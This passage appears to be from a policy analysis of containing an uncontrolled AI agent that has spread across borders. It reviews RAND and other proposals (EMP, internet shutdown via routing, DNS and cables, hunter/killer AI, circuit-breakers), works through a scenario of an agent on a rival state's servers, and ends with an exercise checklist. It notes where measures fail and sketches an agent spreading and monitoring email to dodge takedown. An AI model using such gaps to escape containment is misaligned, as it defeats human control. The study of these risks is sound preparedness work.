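| Global measures | Nobody has authority over the whole world | Worldwide outages or missile launches | The start of a war | Agreement before any crisis |

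Developers can suspend a service within minutes, and they have done so over small faults. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) notes that Google paused Gemini's generation of images of people in February 2024. Suspending a service does not stop a copy that is already running on someone else's server.

It is less clear when a government can step in. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes that companies report an incident to a government agency within 24 hours, and that the agency coordinate emergency containment where appropriate. California already requires a report within 24 hours if an incident creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and from January 2027 New York will require reports of safety incidents within 72 hours. But a government may have the right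 to be told about an incident without having the power to order a shutdown, so a planner needs to check for both.

The response may have to expand abruptly beyond one data centre. Gruetzemacher expects that an incident too big to contain at one facility will usually involve many copies of a system or many agents, so isolating two or three sites is unlikely to be enough. Officials who plan to widen the response gradually could have to consider national network cuts within hours.

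Responders need to know what else a link carries before they cut it. Gruetzemacher recommends that automatic cut-offs "fail safe", meaning they disconnect the system if the cut-off mechanism is compromised. This is a good rule for a company's test network, but it would be dangerous for a cable that carries missile-warning data or a hotline. A rival would see a nuclear power's communications fail and could not use the hotline to ask why.

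### Vermeer's assessment of global measures

Vermeer's *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (RAND, November 2025) examines three measures the United States might take alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect. He assumes an extreme case in which an AI system has spread across the world, or soon will, and threatens imminent catastrophe. He leaves out narrower steps such as cutting the power to a data centre.

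The most drastic option is a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse. A nuclear explosion in space would create a pulse that induces high voltages in wires and antennas on the ground. At its peak strength of 50,000 volts per metre, the pulse would induce 500 volts in a one-centimetre antenna, which could destroy small electronics connected to it. But a windowless building with metal siding weakens the field tenfold, and large data centres may be particularly well shielded.

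The strongest part of the pulse also covers less ground than people tend to imagine. Vermeer estimates that the pulse from one explosion would exceed three-quarters of its peak strength over about 100,000 square kilometres. It would take 50 to 100 explosions to cover the mainland United States at that strength, and about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land. Without setting off an explosion, nobody can know how much equipment would fail. The pulse might also wreck the power grid and leave people less able to fight an AI system that had survived in shielded machines or backups.

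Shutting down the internet would be hard because it has no central switch. Vermeer considers three ways to try:

- **Routing.** The large companies that carry traffic between networks could all stop announcing their routes. Washington would need control of nearly all of them at once, and most are probably based abroad.
- **Names.** The system that turns website names into numerical addresses depends on 13 root servers run by 12 organisations. Nine are based in the United States and the others in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan, so this may be the most practical option. But other computers keep copies of the records, so most lookups would fail only after about a day. A capable AI system could use the numerical addresses anyway.
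- **Physical connections.** There are more than 1,000 exchange points, where networks connect to each other, and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and some important groups of cables could disrupt most traffic, but satellites and private links would remain.

Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI system. People would still have to remove it, and organise that work without the internet while payments, traffic control and some military functions were failing. Other governments would probably conclude that Washington had seized a service the whole world depends on, though the paper doesn't discuss how they would react.

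The third option is to send specialised AI after the uncontrolled system. "Digital vermin", as Vermeer calls them, would copy themselves from machine to machine and use up the computing power the system needs. A "hunter/killer AI" would find and delete copies of the system. Its makers could give it whole data centres to run on, while its target might have to scavenge for computing power. But it might need as much independence as its target to win, and its makers could then lose control of it too.

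Vermeer thinks these tools are more likely to work than the other two options, but he calls them highly speculative. They might also be the easiest to mistake for an attack. A foreign government would see another state's self-spreading software breaking into its computers and deleting data. NotPetya would have looked much the same, and investigators might struggle to distinguish the tool from the AI system it was targeting.

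He concludes that none of the three is likely to be reliable, and that governments should work on prevention and plan with each other before a crisis. He calls the paper preliminary and reports no experiments. Still, his doubts about the pulse and the internet shutdown rest on facts about shielding, warheads and cables that don't depend on what the AI system is like.

### Why an explosion in space could look like a first strike

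Vermeer writes that if the United States used an electromagnetic pulse abroad without talking to other countries and credibly signalling its intent, it would look exactly like a pre-emptive nuclear strike. He adds that nuclear-armed adversaries, and even partners, might respond in kind, because the United States would be using nuclear weapons to cripple other countries' infrastructure.

He doesn't describe what officers in those countries would see, so the following sequence is inferred. Their satellites would detect missile launches, and their radars would then track the incoming warheads. Until the first warhead exploded, nobody could be sure it wouldn't hit a city or a missile base. The explosion would then damage power supplies and communications, as an attacker might do first to stop a government from ordering retaliation. Leaders who feared losing contact with their forces would have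 a strong reason to launch while they still could.

According to Vermeer, the atmosphere has to recover between explosions, so a large operation would have to be spread out over time. To anyone watching, each new launch would look like the next wave of an attack.

Advance notice would hardly solve this. A rival would have to trust that the incoming warheads would destroy only its electrical equipment, and even that would be an act of war. A rival frightened enough of the AI system to consent could switch off its own power stations and data centres with much less damage and no missiles, which would remove most of the reason for using the pulse.

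### What four response plans say about foreign governments

The RAND report on preparedness by Somani and colleagues covers detection, escalation and containment. It recommends fast, flexible containment measures because firewalls and malware detection may not be enough, and containment may fail altogether once an AI system controls a lot of resources. RAND's summary of the report also recommends that developers, AI safety institutes and government departments improve international coordination, but it doesn't specify who should call whom before a network goes down.

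For accidental loss of control, Gruetzemacher proposes "circuit-breakers", which cut connections automatically and are easy to reset, like a halt in stock trading. Against an AI system that resists, he proposes increasingly severe steps, each needing approval from a higher level of government than the last. Officials would keep each step in place until they had verified that the threat was gone, since lifting restrictions too early would undo their progress. If the system is in two countries, this implies that neither can safely reconnect until both have verified that the threat is gone.

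His framework mentions shutdowns across several countries under protocols negotiated in advance. But he sets geopolitics aside, and he calls the lack of discussion of international coordination one of the framework's most significant limitations. He accepts that no country could manage a widely spread incident without cooperating with others or violating their sovereignty.

He suggests that countries may need a protocol that defaults to an emergency shutdown, without further orders, if officials can't reach the people who control critical infrastructure. Such a protocol would be reckless between nuclear powers, because a storm or a conventional attack can also cut communications, and a rival would then see a country shutting down its power and production for no visible reason.

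China's general emergency system has four phases: prevention and preparation, monitoring for warning signs, response, and recovery. A national standards committee applied these phases to generative AI in guidelines updated in September 2025, which sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity. For the response phase, Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers restrict access to a dangerous model and that companies renting out computing power suspend the hardware it needs. Neither proposal is currently Chinese law.

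Chinese regulators can act fast at home. In early 2026 they restricted the use of an AI agent called OpenClaw in state-owned companies and government agencies because of concerns about data security. But under the response measures that Zhang and colleagues list, reports go only to regulators and the public. A separate Chinese safety framework calls for more consensus on tackling loss of control together, but it doesn't give foreign diplomats anyone to contact.

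Only the fourth plan is mainly about relations between governments. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper from the British policy institute Chatham House (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), proposes that governments draft agreements now and sign them when a crisis makes it politically possible. The drafts would have a fixed core and optional parts to suit the crisis. As a precedent, the paper cites an American-led draft on cutting certain refrigerant gases, which was ready years before countries agreed to the cuts in 2016.

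Chatham House also proposes back-channels between governments, joint public statements on who caused a crisis, rapid-response teams from allied countries' AI institutes, and emergency powers that take effect under conditions set in advance. These powers would let a government temporarily restrict AI operations, subject to legal limits and public scrutiny. Governments should tell rivals the conditions beforehand, because an automatic restriction could otherwise surprise them during a dispute.

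These proposals are less suited to a crisis between rivals. Canada would welcome a team of American and British experts, but China would probably treat them as spies. The paper finds that crises rarely lead to cooperation when countries disagree about the cause, as they did over Covid-19. With an uncontrolled agent, they may spend weeks disagreeing about the cause. Wilkinson and colleagues also focus more on the rules that might follow a crisis than on its first few hours.

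None of the four sources covers what an official should say to a rival before taking each containment measure. A planner could start with Gruetzemacher's steps and, for each one, add the domestic authority and a draft notice to foreign governments. The notices could go through the US–China incident channel if it is working, or through embassies if it isn't.

### An agent on a rival's servers

Suppose an uncontrolled agent is disrupting hospital booking systems in state B. B's investigators trace it to 40 rented servers in state A, a rival, but A denies that any such agent exists. State A may not know about it, may be too embarrassed to admit it, or may be running it.

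B can start by blocking traffic from those servers at its own border and moving the hospitals to backup systems. Neither step touches anything in A, and together they reduce the harm B suffers while it waits. The agent may find another route, so the block gives B more time but doesn't solve the problem.

**Unilateral action.** B's cyber command could break into the 40 servers and delete the agent. This is the fastest option and doesn't depend on A's honesty. But A would find foreign military hackers in its networks, and other customers on the same servers might lose their data. B might also destroy evidence of whether A was responsible. B would be responding to harm that has already begun, unlike a state that attacks a rival's AI project to prevent a future danger, but A may not see much difference.

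B could also easily miss a copy. If its hackers have a 95 per cent chance of removing each one, the chance of removing all 40 is:

0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 13 per cent

Suppose State A's engineers have a 99.9 per cent chance of shutting down each copy of the agent, because they can unplug the machines. Suppose also that the agent doubles its number of copies every day while the governments argue.

| Days until A helps | Copies | Chance of removing them all |
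|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 96% |
| 2 | 160 | 85% |
| 5 | 1,280 | 28% |
| 6 | 2,560 | 8% |

In this invented case, A's help is worth more than immediate action by B if the help comes within five days. The calculation assumes that the copies stay on machines A can reach and that each removal succeeds or fails independently. It also leaves out the harm to patients while B waits. If people are dying because ambulances can't find open hospitals, B's leaders can't wait five days for better odds.

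B could ask A for help by sending it the server addresses, the times of the attacks and fingerprints of the agent's files, and asking it to isolate the machines and preserve the logs. The request shouldn't require A to admit anything, since B needs the activity to stop and A may quietly stop it while denying that it happened. A complaint from B's cyber response team to the hosting company might work better than a letter between presidents, since the company can treat it as a routine report of malware.

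The main risk of B's request is that A stalls. A would also learn what B can detect, and if A is behind the attack, it could move the agent or prepare a better excuse. An agent that can read the hosting company's email might also learn of it, so B should send the request by a route the agent is unlikely to see.

The two governments could act jointly. A's engineers could disconnect all the servers at the same moment and copy their disks, while B watched for new activity on its side. Both governments would then reconnect systems in stages. This offers the best chance of finding every copy of the system and gives both sides the same evidence. But it is slow to arrange and exposes secrets, and either side could accuse the other of planting files or hiding a copy.

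A third country could help with the last problem. Wilkinson and colleagues suggest that middle powers such as Singapore, Switzerland and Qatar could provide neutral venues for crisis negotiations. Engineers from one of these countries might also check the disks, so that A wouldn't have to let B's experts into its data centre. The governments would need to choose the engineers in advance, because they would argue about the choice during a crisis.

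B should probably block the traffic, ask A for help within a day or so, and offer joint action in the same message. If A refuses and the agent is putting lives at risk, B may have to act alone. B should then limit itself to the servers it has identified, stay out of government and military systems, save copies of the evidence, and tell A what it is doing as it starts. Telling A earlier could give a dishonest government time to move the agent, while telling it later would leave A to discover the intrusion for itself. If the servers belong to A's armed forces, even a narrow operation could look like the start of a war, so B should accept much more disruption at home before trying one.

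### A checklist for an exercise

The Robot Insurgency exercise run by Smith and colleagues had only American roles. Testing a containment plan requires at least two governments in separate rooms.

1. Show the rival team only what its own sensors and networks would detect. Does it raise its alert level before it gets an explanation?
2. Telephone the people who can order each measure, at night and without warning. How long does it take to reach someone with the authority?
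3. Cut the links that the plan says to cut. Can the players still send a message to the rival?
4. Have the rival deny everything and let the deadline pass. Do the players know what they will do next, and who has to approve it?
5. Make one measure disable a hospital in a neutral country. Who tells that country, and who can restore the service?
6. Reveal halfway through that one side's intelligence service knew about the agent. Which earlier assurances does that side have to correct?
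7. Leave one copy of the agent running. Do the players find it before they lift the restrictions?
8. Ask each team separately what would show that the emergency is over. If their answers differ, which side reconnects first?
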